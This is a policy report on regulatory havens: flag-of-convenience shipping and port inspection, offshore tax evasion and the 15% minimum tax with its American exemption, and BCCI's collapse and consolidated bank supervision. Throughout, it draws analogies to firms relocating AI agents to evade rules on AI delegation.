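American authorities expelled the Pan Jasmine, a Panamanian bulk carrier, in 2021 after inspectors in New Orleans found wood-boring insects in its packing timber. Within months its owners had renamed it Ethra Gold and moved it to another flag. Port inspectors can still find a renamed ship's earlier inspections, because every large ship has an identification number that stays with the hull for life. Global Financial Integrity, a group that campaigns against illicit finance, therefore overstates the effect when it describes the change as effectively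 wiping the ship's record clean. AI agents have no comparable identifier, so if the lender moved its agents to a new company under a new name, a regulator might have no way of telling that they were the same ones.

### A race to the middle

DeSombre's *Flagging Standards* (2006) finds that standards across ship registries converged, although many people had expected competition among registries to lower safety everywhere. Port states, international organisations and trade unions excluded low-standard ships from things their owners wanted, such as access to ports, and this pushed many open registries to raise their standards. For example, unionised dockworkers could refuse to handle a ship whose owner had not signed an acceptable agreement on pay and conditions.

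The traditional maritime states did not regain their old position. To keep shipowners from leaving, some created international registers with looser rules than their ordinary ones, which DeSombre counts as a modest lowering of standards. Norway opened one in 1987 that let owners pay foreign seafarers the wages of their home countries. Port inspectors could require working lifeboats on ships under any flag, but they had no authority to require Norwegian wages.

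Recent inspections mostly support this account. The table gives Paris MoU figures for 2025, and the lists that took effect in July 2026.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 832 | 13 | 1.6% | White |
| Norway | 548 | 10 | 1.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 1,657 | 55 | 3.3% | White |
| Liberia | 2,221 | 105 | 4.7% | White |
| Panama | 1,891 | 103 | 5.4% | White |
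| Comoros | 89 | 21 | 23.6% | Black |
| Cameroon | 35 | 12 | 34.3% | Black |
| Gabon | 2 | 0 | 0% | Too few inspections |

The three big open registries are much closer to Norway than to Cameroon. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the International Chamber of Shipping also found at most one possible weakness, out of 19 criteria, at each of the five largest open registries. The Chamber represents the owners who use these flags, so the port inspectors' figures are better evidence.

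But a flag can be on the White list with a worse than average detention rate. The average was 4.2%, and Liberia and Panama were both above it but still passed easily because the dividing line is 7%. Panama had been on the Grey list until these rankings, and its detention rate rose slightly in 2025, so its promotion probably had more to do with a bad year dropping out of the three-year count than with recent progress. The comparison is also unfair to flags that attract more general cargo ships, which have a detention rate of 6.8%, compared with 2.0% for container ships.

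In Europe, the detention rate has been close to or above 4% every year since 2022, up from 3.0% in 2019, and the Paris MoU could not trace the increase to any particular kind of deficiency. According to the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*, inspectors in Asia and the Pacific carried out a record 35,546 inspections in 2025, and the detention rate there fell again but was still above its pre-pandemic level.

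### Tankers that stay out of port

Port inspection does little to control ships that don't need to use the ports that inspect. At the end of 2022 Western governments imposed a price cap on Russian crude oil, and a fleet of old tankers formed to carry it, along with oil from Iran and Venezuela. The insurer Allianz, cited by Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, estimates that this "shadow fleet" has about 600 tankers, or 17% of the world's tanker fleet, and links it to more than 50 incidents. The ships avoid foreign ports where officials might board them and often transfer oil from ship to ship at sea.

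A tanker can load in Russia, pass Denmark and France, and unload in India without entering the port of any active Paris member. The Paris MoU admits that such ships fall outside its inspection system. India and China inspect foreign ships under other regional agreements, but both buy Russian oil and neither has joined the sanctions, so they have little reason to be strict with the ships that deliver the oil.

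Gabon's register depends on this trade. Intershipping Services, a company in the United Arab Emirates, has run the register since 2018, and by 2024 the register was the world's fastest-growing by tonnage. Inspectors in the Paris region examined only two Gabonese ships in 2025 and detained neither. Gabon is missing from the Black list because a flag needs at least 30 inspections in three years to appear on any list. A ranking of AI havens based only on companies that submitted to inspection would likewise miss havens where few companies did.

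Pressure on the larger registers has moved some of these ships to other registers but has not stopped them. Panama removed tankers linked to Iran's shadow fleet and set age limits for new registrations, and its fleet shrank by 1.9%, according to Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that such removals created business for smaller registers. The EU and the UK imposed sanctions on Intershipping in July 2025, apparently without changing how it operated. Comoros yielded to pressure in August and withdrew its private agents' authority to register ships. Both registers had relied on contractors, as Liberia had since 1948, so how well a contractor runs a register evidently depends on which customers it wants.

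Some owners forge a registration certificate or buy one from a fraudulent registry that claims to act for a country. This can leave them worse off than a lax but genuine flag would, because a ship with a false flag is stateless and any state may enforce its laws against it. In December 2025 American forces seized the tanker Skipper off Venezuela, and Guyana said the ship had been flying its flag falsely. If Guyana had registered the ship, the Americans would normally have needed Guyana's consent to board.

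Cavalcanti de Mello Filho proposes to narrow this difference by letting other states refuse to recognise a flag state's exclusive authority over shadow-fleet ships it knowingly shelters, even though their registration would remain valid. He argues that a state which keeps others from policing a ship has to police it itself. This departs from the usual reading of the Saiga ruling, and he concedes that it may be hard to establish that a flag state is unwilling rather than careless. Powerful navies could also abuse the doctrine by declaring a rival's flag deceitful. Governments have so far preferred a milder approach. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, is preparing guidelines on ship registration, which UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) describes as non-mandatory.

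The lender is more like a container ship than a shadow tanker, because it needs borrowers in the country whose rule it wants to avoid. Whether its services pass through anything like a port is a separate question. A firm whose agents trade on its own account in non-party markets is more like the tanker, and could ignore a ban from party markets as easily as the shadow fleet ignores a ban from Rotterdam.

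## What reduced the use of tax havens, and what did not?

Tax inspectors can't walk into a foreign bank the way port inspectors can board a foreign ship, so for most of the twentieth century people who hid money abroad ran little risk of discovery. Governments have since made hiding money much harder by requiring banks to report foreign customers automatically. They have had less success with companies that report their profits in havens. The main remedy, a 15% minimum tax, has largely exempted American corporate groups since January 2026.

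A dentist in Lyon who keeps $1 million in a Swiss account and doesn't declare the interest is breaking the law, and gets away with it only if the French tax office doesn't find out. Giving the tax office better information can therefore stop the dentist. It won't do much about a software company that books its profits in Ireland, because the company usually does so openly, under rules that give it some choice over where its profits arise.

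### How offshore finance grew

The business of hiding foreigners' wealth began in Switzerland in the 1920s, according to Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues (2023), in *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024*. A Swiss law of 1934 then made it a crime for bankers to reveal their clients' affairs, which is bank secrecy in the strict sense. Even a banker who wanted to help a foreign tax office could go to prison for it.

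After 1945 most governments kept taxes high and limited how much money people could take abroad. From the late 1950s, banks in London took deposits in US dollars and lent them to foreigners, and the Bank of England largely left this business alone. American banks joined in through Caribbean branches, which cost less to run than London offices, and the Cayman Islands passed banking and trust laws in 1966. Britain abolished its controls on moving money abroad in 1979, and many other countries later did the same. By Laffitte's dates, haven reforms became more frequent from the 1970s, which fits this history.

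Alstadsæter and colleagues estimate that households held about $12 trillion of financial wealth offshore at the end of 2022, or 12% of the world's annual output. The estimate relies on a gap in official statistics. If a French resident holds American shares through a Swiss bank, American statisticians record that foreigners own the shares, but French statisticians don't see them and Swiss statisticians correctly leave them out. Recorded liabilities worldwide therefore exceed recorded assets, and the difference gives an idea of how much people hold offshore. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026) cites a later estimate of only 7% of world output, so the total is quite uncertain.

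Before the reforms, nearly all of this money went undeclared. US Senate investigators found that 85 to 95% of American-owned accounts at UBS and Credit Suisse were undeclared in 2007 and 2008.

### Information on request

The first remedy was a treaty that let one tax office ask another about a particular person. French officials had to name a taxpayer and already have well-documented grounds for suspicion, so they could not ask Switzerland for a list of French account holders. They seldom had such grounds, because the evidence was in the Swiss bank.

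Havens mostly refused even these treaties until April 2009, when the G20 group of large economies threatened them with sanctions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that sets many international tax standards, listed 42 havens that fell short of its standards and told each to sign at least 12 treaties. Within five days, all of them had promised to do so, and havens signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year. But almost a third of the 2009 treaties were between havens. These treaties counted towards the 12 but did not help the countries that were losing tax.

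The treaties also produced few requests. The United States made 894 requests under more than 80 treaties from 2006 to 2010, while one Swiss bank alone admitted having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy*, tested what the treaties did to deposits. The Bank for International Settlements, which collects statistics from central banks, gave them confidential figures on how much the residents of each country held in each of 13 havens, every quarter from late 2003 to mid-2011. They estimated an equation of this form:

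log(deposits) = constant + β × treaty + country-pair effect + quarter effect

"Treaty" is 1 if the saver's country and the haven can exchange information in that quarter, and 0 if not. The country-pair effect controls for lasting differences between pairs, such as whether they share a language, and the quarter effect controls for events that hit all havens at once, such as the financial crisis. In the main estimate β was −0.1156, so a treaty reduced deposits by about 11%. Some of the deposits belonged to companies with no reason to fear the treaties. If tax evaders owned about half of all the deposits, their deposits fell by roughly 22%.

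Most deposits that left one haven seem to have moved to another. Each extra treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by 1.2% in every haven that had no treaty with that country, but not in havens that did. Cyprus signed two treaties that met the OECD standard, and its foreign deposits grew by 60% between 2007 and 2011, while Guernsey signed 19 and lost 15%. Total deposits in the havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion.

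The adviser to one of France's richest people planned such a move. After France and Switzerland agreed to exchange information in August 2009, someone taped the adviser discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. He suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had yet promised to exchange information with France. The money came back to France only after the tapes became public.

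The data cover only deposits, which make up about a quarter of what foreigners keep in Swiss banks. The rest is in shares and bonds. The statistics also count an account as Panamanian if a Panamanian shell company holds it for a French owner. But the treaties covered both deposits and shares, so people who moved their deposits probably moved their shares too. Johannesen and Zucman conclude that one agreement with all havens at once would work better than many separate ones, as Elsayyad and Konrad had argued from theory.

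### Automatic exchange

The United States took a different approach in 2010 with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires banks worldwide to report accounts held by Americans. A foreign bank that refuses can lose 30% of certain payments it receives from the United States, and few large banks can do without American investments. FATCA took effect in 2014.

Other governments wanted the same information about their own residents. The OECD published the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) that year, and countries began exchanging data under it in 2017. This is automatic exchange of information, and it works in a few steps:

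1. A bank in, say, Jersey works out where each account holder is resident for tax.
2. It reports the balance, interest, dividends and proceeds from selling assets to Jersey's tax authority.
3. Once a year, Jersey sends the details of French residents to France, those of Danish residents to Denmark, and so on.
4. The home tax office matches the reports with its own taxpayers and compares them with what those people declared.

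With automatic exchange of account information, the French tax office no longer has to suspect a taxpayer of hiding money abroad before it learns of the account. More than 100 countries and territories take part, including most of the important havens, but the United States does not. It receives information about Americans' foreign accounts through its own law, FATCA, and gives other countries much less in return.

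Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, measured the first reaction to the standard (CRS), using the same kind of deposit data from late 2014 to the third quarter of 2017. They compared changes in foreign deposits in havens with changes in other countries, before and after each adopted the CRS, and found that it reduced deposits in havens by 11.5%. A working-paper version dated March 2020, first issued in 2018, gives a figure of 11.9%, or $46 billion. In that version, the fall was 27.9% without EU members, where an earlier EU directive had already had some effect.

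Deposits in the United States, meanwhile, rose by 10.9% relative to other non-haven countries, an increase of $60 billion. The timing suggests that some people moved their money to the one large financial centre outside the system. But the figures don't track individual accounts, and the American increase was bigger than the fall in the havens, so at least some of the money must have come from elsewhere. The data also end just as the first exchanges were taking place, before most account holders could see whether tax offices would use the information.

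Studies with more data found larger effects. One estimates that automatic exchange of information reduced deposits in havens by 25% on average, and that exchange on request reduced them much less (summarised on the website of the EU Tax Observatory, a research laboratory in Paris). Another estimates the fall at 22% (listed in a presentation by Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz, 2023).

### How much evasion is left?

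Deposits are a poor measure of success because people can start paying tax on offshore money without moving it. Total offshore wealth hardly changed relative to the world economy after the CRS began. In their Observatory report, Alstadsæter and colleagues instead estimate how much of this wealth still escapes tax.

The evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers compared CRS reports with records of bank transfers. If a Danish household sent money to its own foreign account in two successive years, the account must have existed at the end of the first year, and the foreign bank should have reported it. No report arrived in about 30% of these cases. The Observatory assumes that the same share of offshore wealth goes unreported worldwide and gives three scenarios for how much tax people evade.

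| Scenario | Evasion on the 30% that goes unreported | Evasion on the 70% that banks report | Share of offshore wealth that escapes tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 0% | 15% |
| Central | 90% | 0% | 27% |
| High | 100% | 10% | 37% |

In the central scenario, 27% of offshore wealth (0.3 × 0.9) escapes tax, compared with 90% or more before. The Observatory's claim that offshore evasion fell by a factor of about three comes from this comparison.

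The direction is convincing, but the factor of three relies on evidence from Denmark alone. Parrinello, who also works at the Observatory, cautions that other countries may not match the Danish result, because the reporting rules have loopholes and the outcome depends heavily on the quality of the data a tax office receives and its capacity to use them. He reports that havens disclose about 40% less wealth than researchers estimate they hold. In one study he cites, strict enforcement in the haven increased the return of money by up to 73%, while lax enforcement had no measurable effect.

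A tax haven has little reason to be strict, because the extra tax goes to another country. A non-party that promised to check whether people at a foreign lender really reviewed its loan refusals would likewise have little reason to be strict.

### Property, companies and passports

The CRS covers bank accounts and securities but not real estate, and some owners responded by moving their money into property. Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2022), in *Will We Ever Be Able to Track Offshore Wealth*, used official records of British property bought by foreign companies. Purchases rose most among companies from the havens that the CRS affected most. They estimated that 24 to 27% of the money that left havens ended up in property. Parrinello's more recent figure for British property is about 9% of the money that left between 2013 and 2016, or $45 billion. The two figures are hard to reconcile.

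A leak let researchers identify 227 owners of property in Dubai who were tax residents of Norway, which taxes wealth. Owning foreign property is legal, but only 66 of them had declared theirs.

Other gaps depend on who formally owns an account. A 2005 EU directive led havens to tax interest paid to EU residents but exempted accounts in the name of a shell company, and more people then used shell companies. The CRS closed that gap, but "active" companies, which earn most of their income from trade, do not have to name their owners. The account holder declares which kind of company it is, and a bank that wants to keep the customer may not check this carefully. In data from 16 countries, companies and other entities held 3% of reported accounts but 48% of the money, and about half of that money belonged to active entities.

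A bank may also leave the reporting to an investment fund or trust company that holds an account with it. In leaked records from a bank on the Isle of Man, 81% of the wealth belonging to residents of CRS countries was in such accounts. Some of these funds and trust companies belonged to the clients they were supposed to report, so those clients were in effect reporting themselves.

A person can buy citizenship in another country, sometimes for as little as $100,000, and tell the bank they live there. The bank then reports the account to the wrong government. Deposits in havens from countries that sell citizenship rose by about 50% after those countries began selling it, according to research that Parrinello cites.

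By January 2026, 75 countries had committed to exchanging information on crypto-assets and 50 on property. These commitments were needed because the standard did not originally cover either. A limit on AI delegation would face similar problems of definition. If it covered loan refusals but not offers at prohibitively high interest rates, a lender's AI agents could make such offers instead of refusing.

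### How companies shift profits

Suppose a company earns a profit of 60 selling software in a country with a 30% tax rate. It owes 18 in tax. If it transfers the rights to the software to a subsidiary in a haven with a 5% tax rate, and the subsidiary charges it a royalty of 50, its profit at home falls to 10. The group now pays 3 in tax at home and 2.5 in the haven, saving 12.5 without relocating any programmers. Groups can also shift profits by having their subsidiaries lend to each other or trade goods and services at artificial prices.

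In *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023), Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated how much profit companies shift to tax havens by comparing the ratio of profits to wages at foreign-owned and local companies in each haven. In Ireland, foreign companies reported nearly €6 of profit for every euro of wages in 2019, while local companies in havens typically reported about €0.50. If foreign companies in a haven paid €10 billion in wages and reported €60 billion in profit, the researchers would count €5 billion as normal and €55 billion as shifted.

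The method gives about $1 trillion of shifted profits for 2022, or 35% of all profits multinationals earned outside their home countries. Alstadsæter and colleagues estimate the lost revenue at nearly 10% of the world's corporate tax. American multinationals account for about 40% of the shifting.

One objection is that foreign companies in havens may really be more profitable. A drug company with a valuable patent earns more per employee than a local builder wherever it is based. Tørsløv and colleagues found that adjusting for differences between industries changed the result little, but industries are broad categories, and the most profitable companies in an industry may also be the most likely to set up in Ireland.

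Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson argue in *Double Counting Accounting* (2020) that widely used American data count some profits twice, once in the subsidiary that earned them and again in the company that owns it. This would exaggerate profit shifting in studies that rely on those data. Alstadsæter and colleagues reply that a newer source, the reports that large multinational groups must file on their profits in each country, also puts the share at about 35% after corrections for double counting.

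The revenue estimate seems weaker than the profit estimate. It applies each country's official tax rate to the profits shifted out of that country, but companies often pay less than the official rate, and some might have invested less if they couldn't use havens. The exact revenue loss is therefore doubtful, but ordinary business activity could hardly explain the $18 million in profit per employee that multinationals report in the British Virgin Islands.

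In 2015 the OECD started a programme against profit shifting that tightened the rules on where companies may book profits and introduced the country-by-country reports. The United States passed its own measures in 2017. The share of foreign profits in havens still stayed at around 35%, though it might have risen without these measures. The figures for 2021 and 2022 are also weak evidence about companies from outside the United States, because the Observatory had no full data for those years and assumed that these companies kept shifting the same share of their profits as in 2020.

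### The 15% minimum tax

In 2021 more than 140 countries and territories agreed that groups with annual revenue above €750 million would pay at least 15% tax in each country. Companies could still book profits in havens, but if a haven charged less than 15%, a top-up tax would make up the difference.

Suppose a group earns 100 in a haven that taxes it at 5%. The rules exclude some profit for real activity, based on the group's payroll and physical assets there. If this exclusion is 20, the top-up tax is:

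(100 − 20) × (15% − 5%) = 8

The group pays 5 + 8 = 13, which is still less than 15. The haven may collect the 8 itself through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the country where the group's ultimate parent company is based collects it under the income inclusion rule. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule.

The group will pay 13 whatever the haven does, so a haven that refuses to charge the 8 only gives that money to another government. Under information exchange, by contrast, the last haven still refusing could expect more customers. Ireland has charged a domestic top-up tax since 2024, and Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15% for large multinational groups in 2025.

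The exclusion for real activity leaves havens some room to compete. If the group moved enough staff and equipment to the haven to raise the exclusion from 20 to 60, the top-up tax would fall from 8 to 4. Alstadsæter and colleagues object that this rewards companies for moving production to low-tax countries. They estimated that the tax, with this and other exceptions, would raise less than 5% of global corporate tax revenue, compared with 9% for a 15% minimum without exceptions. But the exclusion also discourages arrangements that exist only on paper, which may have been governments' main concern.

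The idea of a backup collector would only partly work for a limit on AI delegation. Germany can collect tax that Bermuda chose not to collect, but it can't have a person review the lender's refusals after the fact. It could perhaps charge the lender what fifteen reviewers would have cost, which would remove the reason for leaving, but the applicants still wouldn't get a review.

### The American exemption

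The undertaxed profits rule would have let other countries tax American groups even though the United States had not adopted the minimum tax. In 2025 Congress considered retaliating with section 899, which would have raised American taxes on companies and investors from countries that used the rule. Congress dropped it, and in June the G7 group of large rich economies announced that American groups would get an exemption, according to Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026).

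The 147 countries and territories in the negotiations adopted the details on 5 January 2026. The OECD announced new "safe harbours", or exemptions, for groups whose ultimate parent is in a country that meets minimum taxation requirements. For financial years from 2026, such a group can choose to be exempt from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the official justification is that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. Debevoise says that countries other than the United States may also apply.

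The exemption leaves domestic top-up taxes in place. Danes (2026) notes in *Pillar Two* that the package reaffirms them as countries' main way to protect their own tax base. The result for an American group therefore depends on the haven. The table shows what happens to the 8 from the example.

| Does the haven charge the top-up tax? | Group's parent | Who collects the 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any country | The haven |
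| No | Country that applies the minimum tax | The parent's country |
| No | Country that neither applies it nor has an exemption | Other countries where the group operates |
| No | United States, from 2026 | Nobody, under these rules |

The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, which may recover some of the money. But the FACT Coalition, which campaigns for stricter tax rules, points out that this tax combines a group's profits from all foreign countries. Suppose an American group earns 100 in a haven that taxes it at 5% and another 100 in a country that taxes it at 30%. Its average rate is 17.5%, so it would owe nothing more under a 15% minimum on the combined profits. The international rules apply to each country separately and would still require the 8. The actual American calculation is more complicated, but it also lets groups offset low taxes in a haven with higher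 taxes elsewhere.

The exemption also weakens havens' reason to charge the tax themselves. A haven whose customers are mostly American can now save them money by abolishing its top-up tax, whereas before 2026 other countries could have collected the tax instead. A few havens may find this worthwhile, because the exemption covers the groups responsible for about 40% of profit shifting. Others may not, because they would lose revenue and their European customers would still have to pay the tax elsewhere.

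Each country that applies the minimum tax must implement the exemption itself, according to Skadden (2026). The EU confirmed within weeks that the package applied under its rules, as reported in Fenwick's *What the OECD’s Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals* (2026). American groups still face the full rules for 2024 and 2025, with the first returns due from June 2026, according to Grant Thornton. It will therefore take some years of returns to show whether the exemption increases profit shifting. The OECD has promised a review by 2029.

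The United States has benefited from staying outside both systems. It used access to its financial markets to obtain information from banks worldwide, reported less in return, and probably attracted some of the deposits that left the havens. When the minimum tax threatened its companies, it negotiated an exemption in 2025 by threatening retaliation. Small havens had much less choice, and when threatened with sanctions in 2009, they agreed to comply within a week.

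If the United States declined to join an agreement on AI delegation, the agreement could end up with a similar exemption, on the grounds that American law already supervised AI well enough. The lender might then look for an American parent company. Changing parents is expensive for a multinational with factories in thirty countries, but a lender with one server and a few managers could do it mostly on paper. The OECD will check for a version of this in tax, where its review will examine whether groups have changed their corporate structures to shift profits, according to RegFollower.

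## What did the collapse of BCCI change in bank supervision?

Under the minimum tax, a parent company's home country can collect what a haven leaves untaxed. Bank supervisors had adopted a similar principle decades earlier, called consolidated supervision, which holds that one authority should oversee a whole cross-border banking group, including its foreign branches and subsidiaries. Governments became much stricter about it after they closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in July 1991. Their new rules ended the arrangement BCCI had used, in which no authority was responsible for the whole bank. The rules have worked less well when the responsible authority was too weak, as Iceland's was in 2008, and they don't cover businesses that are not legally banks.

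### A bank with three homes

The Pakistani banker Agha Hasan Abedi founded BCCI in 1972 with backing from Abu Dhabi's ruling family. A holding company in Luxembourg owned two main banks, BCCI SA in Luxembourg and BCCI Overseas in the Cayman Islands, but neither did much business in its legal home. A minister told the British Parliament that the Luxembourg bank had 47 branches in 13 countries and the Cayman bank had 63 in 28 (Hansard, 1992). Other subsidiaries and affiliates had 255 offices. Abedi and his senior managers ran the whole group from London.

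*The BCCI Affair* (Kerry and Brown, 1992), a report for the US Senate, concludes that Abedi designed the group's structure to evade regulation. Its chapter *The Regulators* explains why each authority left the group to somebody else. Luxembourg's supervisor was formally responsible for the bank there, but 98% of the group's activities took place outside its jurisdiction, and it had no right to obtain the records in London. The Cayman Islands licensed banks without really supervising them, which was why banks went there. The Bank of England, which supervised banks in Britain at the time, considered BCCI a foreign bank and expected Luxembourg and Cayman to take the lead.

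BCCI also divided its audits. Ernst & Whinney audited the Luxembourg bank and Price Waterhouse the Cayman one until 1987, when Price Waterhouse took over both. Divided audits can help a dishonest bank hide a bad loan. Suppose the Luxembourg bank has lent $100 million to a shipping company that can't repay. The Cayman bank lends $100 million to a shell company, which passes the money to the shipping company to repay Luxembourg. One auditor sees a loan repaid in full, and the other sees a new loan that isn't due yet. The group still hasn't got its money back, but an auditor would have to see both sets of books to notice.

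A regulator could refuse BCCI because of this structure, without proving fraud. In the mid-1970s John Heimann, then New York's chief bank regulator, found that BCCI was behind an application to buy a local bank. He stopped the purchase because BCCI had two auditors but no central regulator or consolidated accounts, so he couldn't establish its financial condition. BCCI later entered the American market through front men who claimed to be buying banks for themselves. In 1981 the Federal Reserve approved one such purchase, of the Washington banking group later called First American, after the buyers falsely assured it that BCCI was neither financing nor directing them.

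### Nobody wanted the job

BCCI grew from four British offices in 1973 to 45 in 1977. The Bank of England distrusted it, stopped it from opening more branches in 1978, and refused it full recognition as a bank in 1980, but still let it take deposits. The judge Thomas Bingham, who led the official *Inquiry into the Supervision of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International* (1992), thought that even this limited licence was a mistake. He argued that if the Bank of England could not find out how a group did its business, it had a duty to refuse the group a licence. Anthony Nelson, a Treasury minister, replied in Parliament that BCCI had been profitable in 1979, and that neither its auditors nor the Luxembourg authorities had complained. British law also allowed the Bank to rely on a foreign authority's approval.

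Nelson's defence is weaker for later years. In 1985 Luxembourg's supervisor suggested turning BCCI's British branches into a separate British company, so that the Bank of England could become the lead regulator. The Bank discouraged this, and one of its directors, Brian Quinn, later explained that an authority takes the lead for an organisation it believes it can regulate. That December, the Bank's examiners spent a week at BCCI. One of them wrote in a memo that the real head office was on six floors of 100 Leadenhall Street in London, where Abedi and his colleagues managed $15 billion. The examiner proposed offering BCCI better legal status in Britain if it moved those managers out.

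The Bank had an understandable motive for this, since a supervisor that accepted responsibility for BCCI would be blamed if it failed, while one that declined could say Luxembourg was responsible. So a group can escape oversight even when its managers work in a country that is strict and earns nothing from being lax. According to the Chancellor's summary in Hansard, Bingham concluded that the Bank had relied on Luxembourg for too long.

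Luxembourg then pressed for a "college" in which BCCI's supervisors would meet and compare what they knew. Luxembourg, Britain, Spain and Switzerland set one up in 1987. At the first meeting, in April 1988, they discussed BCCI's huge loans to a few borrowers but did not ask for a timetable for reducing them. They also considered inviting other authorities, perhaps including the Americans. Swaleh Naqvi, Abedi's deputy, objected that a larger college would be unmanageable and said he wanted a single supervisor. Kerry and Brown suspect that he mainly wanted to keep the Federal Reserve from learning how much BCCI had lent against First American's shares. The college gave its members more information about BCCI, but none of them had to act on behalf of the whole group.

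### The closure

In April 1990 Price Waterhouse told the Bank of England that BCCI had recorded "false and deceitful" transactions in Cayman and other offshore affiliates, and that it couldn't yet tell the extent of the fraud. The Bank tried to save BCCI. Abu Dhabi agreed to provide $1.2 billion and guarantee the losses, Price Waterhouse signed the accounts, and nobody warned the depositors. The Bank also let BCCI move its head office and records to Abu Dhabi, where American and British investigators were still trying to get access to the records in 1992.

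Robin Leigh-Pemberton, the Bank's governor, argued that isolated frauds happen in banking, and that Britain would have noticeably fewer banks if every fraud led to a closure. But the Bank also tentatively agreed to a plan to split BCCI into three banks, based in London, Abu Dhabi and Hong Kong, which would have divided supervision again.

The Bank of England commissioned a formal investigation from Price Waterhouse in March 1991. The draft report, delivered on 22 June, described significant fraud involving many people inside and outside BCCI. On 5 July the authorities in London, Luxembourg and Grand Cayman closed BCCI's main banks, in what the Bank of England called a coordinated worldwide operation. Kerry and Brown give most of the credit for the closure to Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, who was within weeks of indicting BCCI. An indictment would probably have led customers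 to withdraw their money and brought BCCI down anyway. But the June report also gave the Bank of England enough reason to act, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

BCCI had about a million depositors. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that depositors and creditors would probably lose more than $10 billion. Liquidators recovered most of the creditors' money over the next two decades, so the final loss was much smaller, but many savers waited years to be repaid.

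Members of Parliament disagreed about whether earlier action would have helped. Nelson pointed out that BCCI had $16 billion on its books when it closed and as much as $23.5 billion before that, so an earlier closure might have affected more depositors. Terence Higgins, a fellow Conservative, answered that this depended on how much earlier the closure came, and that losses would have been far smaller if the authorities had refused BCCI its special arrangement and insisted on a single lead regulator. Higgins seems right, because BCCI could not have collected so many deposits if no authority had been willing to license it without a lead regulator.

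### The agreements of 1975 and 1983

Before BCCI collapsed, the world's main bank supervisors had agreed twice on how to share responsibility for international banks. After several bank failures in 1974, the large industrial countries set up a committee that meets in Basel. Its first guidelines on cooperation, published as *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1975), are known as the Concordat. *International Coordination of Bank Supervision* (1986), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes the supervisors' fear of a "competition in laxity", in which banks would open offices where supervision was weakest and their home supervisors might relax their own rules in response.

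In 1982 the Italian bank Banco Ambrosiano collapsed and its Luxembourg holding company defaulted. Neither Italy nor Luxembourg accepted responsibility for the holding company. Within a year the Basel Committee rewrote its Concordat as *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983), which made consolidated supervision a central principle. Suppose a country caps a bank's loans to one borrower at 25% of its capital, and a group with $400 million of capital has four foreign subsidiaries that each lend $60 million to the same family. Each loan may satisfy the local supervisor, but the total of $240 million is 60% of the group's capital. Under consolidated supervision, the home supervisor adds up the loans and sees the problem, so the group gains less from putting them in a lax country.

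The 1983 principles worked best for groups with a bank at the top, because that bank's supervisor could supervise the rest, but BCCI had a holding company at the top. The committee had foreseen such groups, but asked the supervisors of the separate banks only to "endeavour to coordinate". The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive of 13 June 1983 on the supervision of credit institutions* (1983) left a similar gap, because it required consolidated supervision only where one credit institution owned all or part of another.

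This gap doesn't fully excuse the Bank of England. The 1983 principles already advised a host country to discourage a foreign bank from operating offices there, or forbid it where possible, when the host thought the parent bank was inadequately supervised. But the principles were only recommendations, and GAO noted that the committee couldn't make its members adopt them.

### The 1992 standards

A year after the closure, the Basel Committee turned some of these recommendations into four minimum standards that its members would expect each other to meet. The table compares these standards, from *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992), with BCCI's situation.

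| Standard | BCCI before its closure |
|---|---|
| A capable home authority supervises the whole group | Luxembourg couldn't do it, and London didn't want to |
| Home and host authorities both consent to each new foreign office | No authority controlled the whole group's expansion |
| The home authority can gather information from foreign offices | Luxembourg had no right to the records in London |
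| The host can refuse or restrict a bank if the other standards are not met | Britain stopped new branches but let the existing ones carry on |

The committee said a capable home authority should receive figures for the group's worldwide business and check them, by visiting offices if necessary. It should also be able to block company structures that hinder supervision and stop the group from opening offices in particular countries. If the group's managers work outside its legal home, and the authority in either country thinks the usual division of duties is unsuitable, the two authorities have to explicitly agree which has primary responsibility. An authority that does nothing accepts the usual division. The Bank of England's discovery at Leadenhall Street would have called for such an agreement.

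The host's right to refuse a bank makes the other standards enforceable, much as the power to detain ships does in port inspection. The Cayman Islands could still license banks without supervising them, but a bank with only that licence should no longer be able to open in London or New York. The committee allowed two exceptions. A host may admit a bank whose home authority is still "actively working" towards the standards, and it may admit one whose home authority falls short if the host supervises the local offices itself.

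The United States had already put much of this into law. Its Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act of 1991 barred foreign banks from opening offices unless a home authority supervised the whole group and the bank agreed to give American regulators the information they wanted. It also let federal regulators close a foreign bank's American offices for illegal or unsound practices. Kerry and Brown objected that a home supervisor in a lax jurisdiction could satisfy the act if it was formally responsible for the whole group. In 1996 Congress loosened the rule by letting the Federal Reserve admit banks whose home authorities were still working towards consolidated supervision.

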